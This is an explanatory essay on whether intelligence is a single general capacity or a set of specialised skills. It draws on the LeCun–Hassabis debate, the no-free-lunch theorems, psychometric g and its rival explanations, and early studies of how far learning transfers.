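# General intelligence or specialised skills, and what each implies for AI that excels in one domain

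## What it means to call intelligence general or specialised

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether intelligence is one capacity that serves every task or a collection of separate skills. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the same argument. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes two traditions in the field. In one, Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, saw the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs, and on this view a machine would become intelligent by accumulating enough of them. In the other, Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a child's brain is like a blank notebook, with little mechanism and a great capacity to learn, and that a machine might start out the same way.

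The disagreement matters in practice once a machine becomes very good at one thing, such as breaking into computers. Anyone who thinks of intelligence as a single capacity will expect that machine to be good at many other things, perhaps including knowing what it is, what it can do and where it is running. If intelligence is instead a collection of specialised skills, success at hacking is evidence only of skill at hacking, and every other ability needs its own evidence. It is hard to settle this by asking whether the machine's intelligence is "general", because people use that word for at least four different claims.

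### Language models and their training

The question now arises mostly about language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network, including websites, books and program code. At each point the network predicts the next fragment, and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that fragment more probable. Developers don't have to label the text by domain, meaning a family of tasks that share knowledge and methods, such as chess, medicine or computer security. Text from all domains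 adjusts the same weights, and the result is a general-purpose model, one that can attempt tasks in many domains.

Developers then train the model further. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as example conversations or worked medical cases. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own scored attempts instead of on text to copy. The model tries a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This suits work where success is easy to check, such as software, where code can be tested. Both methods change the weights set in pretraining, so training to improve one skill may unintentionally change others. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so any new information has to be in the text the model is given.

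### Four claims in one word

Calling intelligence general can simply mean that a system does many tasks (breadth). It can also mean that those who are better at one task tend to be better at others (correlation), or that learning one task improves performance on another (transfer). Transfer is called near if the two tasks are alike and far if they are not. Some people instead mean that a single mechanism performs all the tasks.

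Correlation describes a group, whereas the other three can apply to a single system. One person's scores in arithmetic and vocabulary can't show whether the two are correlated, which requires scores from a few hundred people.

A pocket calculator has shared machinery, because the same adding circuit can also subtract and, by repetition, multiply. But it has no breadth beyond arithmetic, and the idea of transfer does not apply to it because it never learns. A chess engine is just as narrow. If a hundred engines were scored separately on openings, tactics and endgames, one would expect the scores to correlate strongly, because a faster computer looks further ahead in every kind of position. Correlation can therefore be high among systems that do only one thing, and how much it shows about generality depends on the range of tasks tested.

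People have a broad range of mental abilities, at least by human standards. Their scores on different mental tests also all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists summarise with a statistic called the general factor, or g. Neither fact establishes that learning Latin helps with algebra or that the same brain mechanism handles both subjects, and psychologists still dispute both claims.

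A language model clearly has breadth, but that doesn't show that it transfers what it learns between domains. It can answer questions on law and cookery, but developers trained it on text about both, and a system could in principle learn each domain separately. The model has shared machinery in the crude sense that one set of weights produces every answer, but researchers have to examine the network to find out whether it uses the same parts for both subjects. Breadth also doesn't imply even ability. In an interview reproduced in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis described the models of the day as very strong in some things and "surprisingly weak and flawed" in others.

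What hacking skill implies about other abilities also depends on which of the four meanings of general intelligence we use. If we mean only breadth, a system that hacks and also writes good poetry has two skills, and the first was no reason to expect the second. If we mean correlation, a high hacking score makes other high scores more likely, provided that the system resembles the ones that showed the correlation. A purpose-built hacking program might break the pattern completely. If we mean transfer, training on hacking would have raised the other abilities. Shared machinery supports the strongest inference, because if the mechanism that finds a flaw in a program were also the mechanism for self-knowledge, a system with the first ability would have at least part of the second.

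### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent figures in AI argued publicly over whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it does not. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed.

LeCun argued that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. He thinks people are terrible at chess, for example, because good play requires exploring a large tree of possible moves, and we have neither the speed nor the memory for it. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) also reports his remark that many animals beat us at particular tasks. LeCun thinks we seem general to ourselves because we judge our range by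 the problems we can think of, which are the ones our minds can grasp, and leave out those we cannot imagine.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. For him, generality concerns what the architecture could learn in principle. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer and can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Hassabis holds that brains and large AI models are both approximately Turing machines, able to learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

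LeCun means breadth, measured against all possible tasks. Hassabis means partly breadth in principle and partly shared machinery, one architecture that could learn whatever it encounters. Neither mentions correlation. The closest either comes to transfer is the remark about hunter-gatherers, whose abilities served one set of tasks and turned out to serve a very different set. But the "training" there was evolution, so the example is little evidence about whether studying chess makes a person better at anything else. A learner that started from nothing on each new task would fit Hassabis's description without any transfer.

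His argument from Turing machines also proves too much, because a cheap laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and nobody thinks that this makes it intelligent. The difficulty lies entirely in finding the right program from experience, not in being able to run any program. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, makes the related objection that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, their finite memory, time and attention let them handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

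LeCun is surely right that people can handle only a sliver of all possible problems, but this is true of every finite system, so it supports his case less than he might like. Measured against all possible problems, a person, a chess engine and a calculator all score close to zero, which hides the difference that the word "general" was supposed to mark. People can learn medicine and plumbing as well as chess, while a chess engine only plays chess. Hassabis describes that difference better, but LeCun is right that human breadth does not imply a faculty that works on everything.

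Hassabis and LeCun disagreed less about existing AI systems than their tone suggests. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that a month later both said the language models of the time fell short of human-level intelligence. Hassabis thought one or two breakthroughs might be enough to reach it, while LeCun wanted a completely different approach. Kahn also reports that Hassabis defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. This definition again treats generality as breadth, but measures it against human abilities, a much less demanding standard than being able to learn anything computable.

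### No free lunch

Hassabis was referring to the no-free-lunch theorems when he conceded that finite systems must specialise. Many people cite these theorems as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

Suppose there are ten mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, and a learner has found out which label applies to nine of them. There are 1,024 ways to label ten mushrooms, and only two fit what the learner knows, one with the last mushroom edible and one with it poisonous. If all 1,024 labellings were equally likely at first, these two are still equally likely, even if the other nine mushrooms were red and poisonous and the tenth is also red. A learner that predicts "poisonous", one that predicts "edible" and one that tosses a coin will therefore each be right half the time. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the general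 result that every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. A second version, which doesn't involve an average, is that for any learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly.

Mathematically, no learner is best on every problem, which rules out any definition of AGI that requires top performance on all of them.

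But the mushroom example assumed that every labelling is equally likely. In that case, neither colour nor anything else carries information about poison, and past examples are no guide to new ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption absurd for real situations, because the world we learn from is full of structure. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the closely related problem of searching for the best solution. All search methods perform equally well, on average over a finite set of equally likely problems, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Roughly, this means that whenever the set contains a problem, it also contains every scrambled version of it. For example, if one problem is to find the highest peak on a map, the set must also contain every map made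 by shuffling the heights among the grid squares, each just as likely as the original. Real landscapes have slopes, which is why walking uphill works. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

Goldblum and colleagues put the point in terms of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a million zeros have low complexity and a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Nearly all possible data are like the coin tosses, and at most about two strings in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real-world data compress well, though, and Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks also favour simple patterns, even outside the domains they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects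 such as advertising clicks and airline delays as images, then trained computer vision networks on them. The tables have no spatial structure for such networks to exploit, but the networks still learned well enough for Goldblum and colleagues to prove bounds on their error that account for most of their performance. Language models with random weights also favoured simple continuations of number sequences before any training.

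This makes a broadly good learner possible and explains why engineers have been able to replace many specialised methods with a few kinds of neural network. However, it is evidence only about a shared method of learning. The networks started from scratch on each table, and nothing in the experiment suggests that practice at predicting flight delays helps with predicting clicks, so one can accept the whole argument and still doubt that skills transfer much between tasks.

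### Two definitions of intelligence

The remedy for no free lunch is to count simple problems for more than complicated ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that with such a weighting some learners do come out ahead, although the ideal ones are computable only in the limit. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had already made the same weighting the centre of a definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, summarise a large number of informal definitions in one sentence, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn the sentence into a formula:

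Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives signals and responds with actions. Each μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that sends the agent observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's score in an environment, meaning the total reward it can expect there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each additional bit. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Υ (upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its weighted scores across all environments in E.

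Legg and Hutter consider Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. It scores very high on chess, but its Υ is very low because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue does nothing else. A trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, has a higher Υ because it gets a little reward in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter also observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. They are less sure how a human would score. Much of the brain processes signals from human sense organs, so they wonder whether our universal intelligence is all that high, a doubt LeCun also raised eighteen years later.

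The formula measures breadth and places no restriction on how the agent works internally, so a collection of separate specialists could do as well as a single mechanism. Nobody can calculate it, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. A more basic objection is that the results depend on the weights given to environments, which rest on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to the razor. Someone who saw no reason to favour simple environments could choose other weights and might rank the agents differently.

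Chollet objects instead to measuring intelligence by performance. He argues that developers can push a system to any level of skill at a task by giving it unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, so its score is very weak evidence of how it would cope with something new. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the tasks differ from what it had met before (the generalisation difficulty). If two students get the same mark in an exam, one after a weekend's reading and the other after two years of lessons, they have equal skill, but Chollet's definition ranks the first as more intelligent.

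When a person plays chess very well, we infer that the person is intelligent. Chollet thinks this inference is sound because nobody is born knowing chess, and humans can only master it by using an ability to learn that would have worked on many other things. The inference fails for Deep Blue, which acquired its skill in a different way. Chollet concludes that skill at a task doesn't by itself demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. Similarly, a human hacker who can break into a well-defended network has usually shown an ability to learn many other things, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of a machine without asking how it got its skill.

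LeCun has since taken a similar position. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he sees intelligence in the ability to solve new problems without prior training, rather than in accumulated knowledge or learned skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient skill acquisition as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet also proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles meant to require little beyond the basic knowledge that all humans share. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that ARC may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

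Chollet's definition is hard to apply to a language model. Like Kasparov, and unlike Deep Blue, a language model learned its skills rather than having its rules written by hand. But it learned them from more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and that text may include tasks very similar to those in the test, or even the answers. Chollet complained in 2019 that systems could draw on knowledge from pretraining on benchmarks of this sort. A model that finds a flaw in an unfamiliar program may have worked it out or may have recognised a variant of something in its training data, and its score would be the same either way.

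## How a general factor is found in human test scores, and what could produce it

Psychologists have used correlations to measure generality for more than a century. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman took the class rankings of boys at a preparatory school in classics, French, English and mathematics. He added a ranking of their musical talent and a test of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, then calculated the correlation between every pair of the six measures. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means knowing one score doesn't help you guess the other.

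All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and pitch. This pattern, called the positive manifold, has held up very well since. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) notes that it appears in many populations and does not depend on the exact tasks in the test.

Spearman was more struck by the order of the correlations. Every other measure correlated most strongly with classics, usually followed by French, English and mathematics. Even music correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with hearing small differences in pitch (0.40). If each pair of skills were correlated for its own reason, music and pitch should have been one of the most closely correlated pairs. The pattern suggests instead that all six measures depend on the same factor to different degrees, with classics depending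 on it most.

Measurement error makes correlations look smaller than they are, so Spearman also devised a correction. He divided the average correlation between two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. At a village school, gradings of the children's intelligence correlated on average at 0.38 with tests of their senses, while the gradings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25. The correction gives 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. Spearman concluded that what the gradings had in common was exactly what the sensory tests had in common.

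To check the formula, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52 because both often missed. The correction raised this to 1.00, which was right because they had aimed at the same bands. The formula is sound, but dividing by small and uncertain numbers magnifies any error in them. Spearman's main test of pitch covered only 22 boys, and in a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true one between about 0.33 and 0.85. His claim about the senses therefore deserves much less trust than the positive manifold.

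### Extracting a factor

The simplest version of Spearman's idea is an equation for each test:

score = w × g + e

Here each person has a single value of g, which applies to every test. The weight w, which psychologists call the test's loading, is the same for everyone who takes that test. The remainder e covers whatever affects that test alone, including luck. Researchers put all the scores on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and assume that the remainders are independent of g and of one another. Two tests then have only g in common, so the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

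Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, reasoning 0.7, arithmetic 0.6 and memory for digits 0.5. Vocabulary and reasoning should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and every other pair should likewise correlate at the product of its two loadings.

| | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | | | 0.30 |

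A researcher has only the correlations and must work out the loadings from them. To find vocabulary's loading, the researcher multiplies its correlation with reasoning by its correlation with arithmetic, then divides by the correlation between reasoning and arithmetic. The loadings of reasoning and arithmetic cancel out, leaving the square of vocabulary's loading. This is 0.56 × 0.48/0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Using digit memory in place of arithmetic gives 0.56 × 0.40/0.35, which is also 0.64.

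That agreement was not guaranteed, because the model has only four loadings to fit six correlations. Most tables of six positive correlations would not fit. A quick way to check is to split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. The three possible splits should give the same product, and here they all give 0.168 (0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42). Real scores never match this neatly, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings that fit best, then test whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would explain.

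The square of a test's loading is the share of the differences in its scores (the variance) that g accounts for. In the example, this is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for digit memory, with an average of about 44% across the tests. Many researchers use a slightly different method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between people. In the same table, the first component covers about 57% of the variance, more than g does, because it also includes some of the variance peculiar to each test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper mainly about general factors in AI benchmarks, Krakauer (2026) says the first component typically covers 40 to 60% of the variance in human test batteries, so the invented example is fairly realistic.

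A person's abilities can still be quite uneven with a general factor of this size. At a correlation of 0.56, people who score two standard deviations above average in vocabulary, roughly the top 2%, would be expected to score about 1.1 standard deviations above average in reasoning. But if the scores follow a bell curve, about one in eleven of these people will be below average in reasoning, and about one in five will be below average at remembering digits.

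### Broad and narrow abilities

One factor is rarely enough for a real battery, because two tests that closely resemble each other correlate more than their loadings on g would suggest. Spearman already knew this. He compared a pair of Latin measures (translation and grammar) with a pair of French ones (prose and dictation). The average correlation across the two languages was 0.59, against 0.66 within Latin and 0.71 within French. His correction gives 0.59/√(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86, so what the Latin measures share overlaps heavily with what the French measures share but is not identical to it. Squaring 0.86 gives 74%, and Spearman attributed the remaining 26% to abilities specific to each language.

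Later psychologists used the same reasoning at a larger scale. They extract one factor for each cluster of similar tests, then a further factor from the correlations among those factors. In a 1993 survey of such studies, John Carroll arranged abilities in three levels, with g at the top, a few broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the base. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which is abstract problem-solving that depends little on prior knowledge, and crystallised knowledge, such as vocabulary. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More Than “Just 1 g”?*, also mention processing speed and short-term memory, and say that such models typically have four or five broad factors.

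Some psychologists reject placing g at the top of the hierarchy of abilities, or think it matters little even if it belongs there. Krakauer cites Louis Thurstone (1938) and Howard Gardner (1983) for the objection that a single number merges abilities that are more informative when kept separate. Thurstone proposed several primary mental abilities, and Gardner proposed several intelligences, including a musical one.

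Psychometricians usually answer Thurstone that separate abilities and a general factor can both be valid descriptions of the same scores. For example, one can describe Spearman's language scores as a Latin factor and a French factor that correlate at 0.86, or as one general factor with a smaller factor for each language. As long as the separate abilities correlate positively, a higher-level general factor, g, can be derived from their correlations.

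Gardner's theory is harder to reconcile with the data if it means that the intelligences are independent, because correlations between them should then be close to zero. Across Spearman's whole group, musical talent correlated positively with everything else, even though the best musician was far from the top of the school in other subjects. But test batteries barely cover the social and bodily skills on Gardner's list, so scores in vocabulary and arithmetic can't be used to tell whether those skills belong to the positive manifold.

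Factor scores are also useful in practice, even without knowing what g is. Krakauer describes g as a strong predictor of educational attainment, job performance and health. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports that specific abilities add something to these predictions. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that about half of the variance in measured intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80.

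### A single capacity

The most obvious explanation for the positive manifold is that g corresponds to a real property of the brain, which people have in different amounts and which every mental task draws on. Scores on vocabulary and reasoning tests would then correlate because both depend on this property, and they would not correlate among people who had the same amount of it.

In 1904 Spearman left open what the common function was, and even whether it was one function or a group of them. He later linked it to "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. Arthur Jensen, a prominent later defender of g, pointed to how quickly or efficiently the brain processes information. Other researchers have suggested working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), brain size or how easily neurons form new connections. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that ample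 evidence shows such things matter for intelligence, but note that none is generally accepted as the single cause. They also find Jensen's position unclear, because he sometimes treated g as a statistical construct that need not match any single process.

This explanation is simple and fits the table of correlations perfectly. But other causes can produce the same table, so the fit doesn't show that a general capacity exists.

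### Many small elements

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that Godfrey Thomson saw as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. He proposed that each test draws on many small, independent elements in the mind, which he called bonds, and that different tests happen to share some of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each of which works well in some people and badly in others, independently of the rest. A vocabulary test draws on a random 640 of them, a reasoning test on 490, an arithmetic test on 360 and a digit memory test on 250. A person's score on a test is the sum of how well its elements work. The vocabulary and reasoning tests share about 1,000 × 0.64 × 0.49 = 314 elements. The correlation between two tests' scores is the number of elements they share divided by the square root of the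 product of the numbers each uses, so for vocabulary and reasoning it is 314/√(640 × 490) = 0.56.

If two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the elements, the expected correlation between them is √(p₁p₂). The square roots of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25 are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so the six expected correlations are exactly those in the table above. A factor analyst would find that g fits these scores perfectly, although no element in the model is general.

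The sum of all 1,000 elements is still a general quantity of a kind. The vocabulary score correlates with this sum at √0.64 = 0.8, which is its loading on g, and each of the other tests also correlates with the sum at its own loading. Extracting g therefore amounts to estimating how good a person's elements are overall. This lends some support to the argument of Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, that Thomson's model merely restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. Tredoux also argues that Thomson himself disavowed any commitment to the model as a picture of how the mind works. But a total is not a mechanism. Two people with the same total could differ widely in which elements are good, and the total can be raised only by improving some of the elements. *Measuring mental capacity*, which shows how to fit Thomson's model to test scores, calls it statistically indistinguishable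 from Spearman's but maintains that the two give radically different accounts of the brain.

Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised several objections to Thomson's theory, which van der Maas and colleagues summarise. If the theory is right, a narrow test should draw on few elements and so have a low loading on the general factor, but some very narrow tests have high ones. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like nearly the same task, yet they correlate only modestly, while tasks that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, consistently correlate highly. Brain damage can also impair one ability and spare the rest, which is hard to explain if every ability draws on elements scattered at random. The brain damage objection seems to me the most serious, although it counts mainly against random sampling. The other two assume that one can tell how many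 elements a test uses, and which ones, by looking at it, and nobody can really do that.

### Abilities that help one another

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities correlate because each one helps the others to grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies for solving problems, and good strategies make more efficient use of memory. Language and thinking support each other in a similar way. They call this mutualism, after relationships in nature from which two species both benefit, and they adapted their equation from models of animal populations:

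dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all other abilities j

The left side is how fast ability xᵢ grows. In the middle part, aᵢ sets the pace and Kᵢ is a limit, such as the size of the relevant part of the brain. On its own, an ability grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and stops at Kᵢ. The last part is the growth added by other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j boosts ability i. The limits differ from person to person, but M is the same for everyone.

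If two abilities help each other with the same strength M, between 0 and 1, they stop growing when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. Solving these gives x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂)/(1 − M²) and x₂ = (K₂ + MK₁)/(1 − M²), so each ability depends on both limits, K₁ and K₂. If the limits are independent and vary equally between people, the variance of each ability is proportional to 1 + M², and the covariance (how much they vary together) is proportional to 2M. The correlation is therefore 2M/(1 + M²).

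Without mutual help the correlation is zero. An M of 0.1 gives a correlation of about 0.2, and an M of 0.31 gives 0.56, the figure for vocabulary and reasoning in the table. With more abilities, much weaker help can produce similar correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 16 abilities whose limits were independent, and set M to only 0.05 between every pair. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the scores well. When they set M to 0.08 within groups of four abilities and 0.02 between groups, they got four group factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy. The correlations stayed positive even when about a fifth of the links were harmful.

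In this model, people can be equally able for different reasons. One person may have unusually high limits in memory, another in language, and a third may have no low limits in any area. In each case, the advantage spreads to other abilities. If a single capacity produced the general factor instead, equally able people would have similar levels of that capacity.

Mutualism can also explain why test scores in early childhood predict adult scores poorly. In a 1949 study, test performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18, though the correlation rose considerably for tests taken later in childhood. The mutualism model's growth equation produces this pattern because early performance depends on starting values and speed of growth, which don't affect the level an ability finally reaches. However, van der Maas and colleagues got the same rise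 when they simulated a general capacity with the same equation, so the pattern is not evidence for mutualism in particular.

Their model explains the genetic findings less well. Tests with high loadings on g also tend to be more heritable, and abilities strengthening one another would not produce this pattern on its own. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce it by letting the genetic influences on different abilities' limits correlate slightly, but they concede that such correlations undermine the idea behind the model. If the limits already vary together, a general influence exists before the abilities start to strengthen one another.

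### Overlapping processes

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) returned to Thomson's idea that tests share components, but made the components less random. According to the summary of the theory in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), a test draws on two kinds of process. Some are specific to a domain, such as language or spatial thinking. Others are processes of executive attention, which keep a person's mind on the task and away from distractions, and tests in every domain use them. There are several of these general processes, and no test has to use them all.

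In a simplified version of the theory, there are ten independent attention processes and ten processes for each domain. Each test uses six attention processes and four from its own domain, all chosen at random, and a score is the sum of the ten. A verbal test and a spatial test share on average 10 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6 attention processes, which gives an expected correlation of 0.36. Two verbal tests also share on average 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 verbal processes, so their expected correlation is 0.52. All the correlations are positive, but those within a domain are higher. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain the clustering of similar tests in the same way. The theory therefore yields broad abilities as well as g, whereas Thomson's purely random sampling yields only g.

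Kovacs and Conway's model is more complex than this sum. It gives the probability that a person will solve a given problem as a function of several separate abilities, none of which is g.

*A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016), a reply published the same year, claimed that the theory amplifies g theory instead of opposing it. The two theories are certainly closer than Spearman's and Thomson's. A handful of attention processes that nearly every test uses is already quite close to a general capacity, and if those processes correlated strongly with one another, little of the disagreement would seem to remain. If they vary independently, one person could be excellent at ignoring distractions but poor at switching between tasks, and a single score for general intelligence would hide the difference.

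### Telling the explanations apart

Correlations are of limited help in choosing between these explanations, because Spearman's and Thomson's models produce the same ones. Mutualism does too in the simplest case, where all abilities help one another equally, but van der Maas and colleagues point out that some arrangements, such as abilities that help one another in a circle, match no factor model. To find such a pattern, researchers would need to know which abilities to examine, and they have not agreed on a list of the basic ones.

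Defenders of a single capacity often cite the agreement between test batteries. Krakauer reports a 2004 study in which independently constructed batteries, ostensibly measuring different abilities, gave g factors that correlated above 0.95. This is strong evidence that g is not an artifact of the choice of tests. It is weaker evidence for a single capacity, because Thomson's model leads to the same result. If two batteries each draw on most of the 1,000 elements, their g factors both estimate the same total and must agree closely. Mutualism also leads to close agreement if both batteries cover abilities that are well connected to the rest.

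If g were a single capacity, researchers should eventually be able to find it and measure it directly, and their failure so far counts against the idea. Van der Maas and colleagues add that no single gene strongly influences intelligence, as one would expect if many separate limits matter. But many genes could also affect one property. A commenter on *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, a statistical analysis by the blogger dynomight (2021), compared g to temperature, which is a single quantity with uniform effects even though sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all raise it. Having many causes therefore does not show that g is only a summary.

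The highest loadings give mixed evidence about what produces the general factor. Sarraf and colleagues cite a large study of several batteries in which fluid reasoning was statistically indistinguishable from g. This fits process overlap theory, since solving unfamiliar problems demands a lot of attention, but it fits a single capacity for reasoning equally well. But among individual tests, rather than broad abilities, tests of knowledge such as vocabulary usually have the highest loadings, and saying what a word means takes little concentration. One possible explanation is that people who reason well learn more words over the years. Sarraf and colleagues regard the direct evidence for this as weak, and perhaps the most thorough test of it produced evidence against it. They propose that there are two general factors, one a cause and the other a summary, but this is not an established finding.

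Other animals don't go to school or practise taking tests, so if mice that are good at one task tend to be good at others, education can't be the whole explanation for the positive manifold. Krakauer mentions evidence for g in mice, and notes that Burkart and colleagues extended the argument over correlation and causation to many species in 2017. However, a frightened or sick mouse will do badly in every maze, which would produce positive correlations without any general intelligence. It also matters whether researchers compare individuals or species, because monkeys might outperform mice at everything even if abilities were uncorrelated among individual monkeys. Even a well-established g in mice wouldn't rule out any of the four explanations, because a mouse brain too could have a single capacity, shared elements or abilities that support one another.

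Studies of training, and of people who have lost one ability through brain damage, are a better guide to what produces the general factor than more correlations, because they show what happens to other abilities when one changes. Mutualism implies that a lasting improvement in one ability should spread to those it helps, at least while they are still developing. In Thomson's model, the gain should reach only tests that share the improved elements. If all tests depend on a single capacity, gains from training should spread only if the training raises that capacity.

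### An index or a cause

The four explanations reflect a disagreement about what kind of thing g is. Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish psychometric g, the factor that the calculation produces, from psychological g, a real property that explains why people differ. Hardly anyone in the field disputes psychometric g, but psychological g is controversial. Factor analysis cannot establish that it exists, because the calculation gives the same result either way.

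Dynomight looked at a battery of physical tests, including hand grip and pull-ups, that several hundred college students in Michigan had taken. Most of the correlations between the tests were positive and none were negative, so one could extract a general factor of fitness from them. This factor would be a reasonable way to rank the students by fitness, but few people would conclude that the body contains a single substance called fitness that powers both the hands and the lungs.

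Statisticians call a quantity formative if it only summarises its components, and reflective if it causes them. In his later work, Spearman treated g as reflective, a cause of the scores. Kovacs and Conway (2019) redefine IQ as a formative index of several specific abilities rather than a reflection of one underlying ability. Van der Maas and colleagues' model also implies that g is formative, but in their model the components influence one another.

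Whether g is a cause or only an index makes little difference to predicting a stranger's scores, because someone with an excellent vocabulary is likely to be good at arithmetic either way. It matters much more to someone trying to raise a score. If g is a cause, whatever raises it will improve vocabulary, reasoning, arithmetic and digit memory together, each in proportion to its loading on g. If g is only an index, a pupil who spends a year learning words will raise it through the vocabulary score alone, and may be no better at arithmetic than before.

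## How far learning transfers in people, and where human skills come apart

Schools have long defended Latin as training for reasoning in general, as well as for reading Virgil. This is a claim about far transfer, and psychologists have been testing such claims for more than a century.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had five people practise marking every word containing both an e and an s in a book. Before and after, they also did similar tasks, such as marking words with other pairs of letters, finding misspelled words and picking out each A from 500 jumbled capitals. If the practice had improved a general power of observation, they should have gained about as much on these tasks as on the practised one.

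They gained much less, and more often in speed than in accuracy. In a further trial, one person practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, which cut the time needed by 30% and halved the errors. On other parts of speech, their time fell by only about 4%, while errors rose from 15 to 50. A small gain in speed could come from taking a test twice, since eight people who did not practise between tests also got 5 to 14% quicker.

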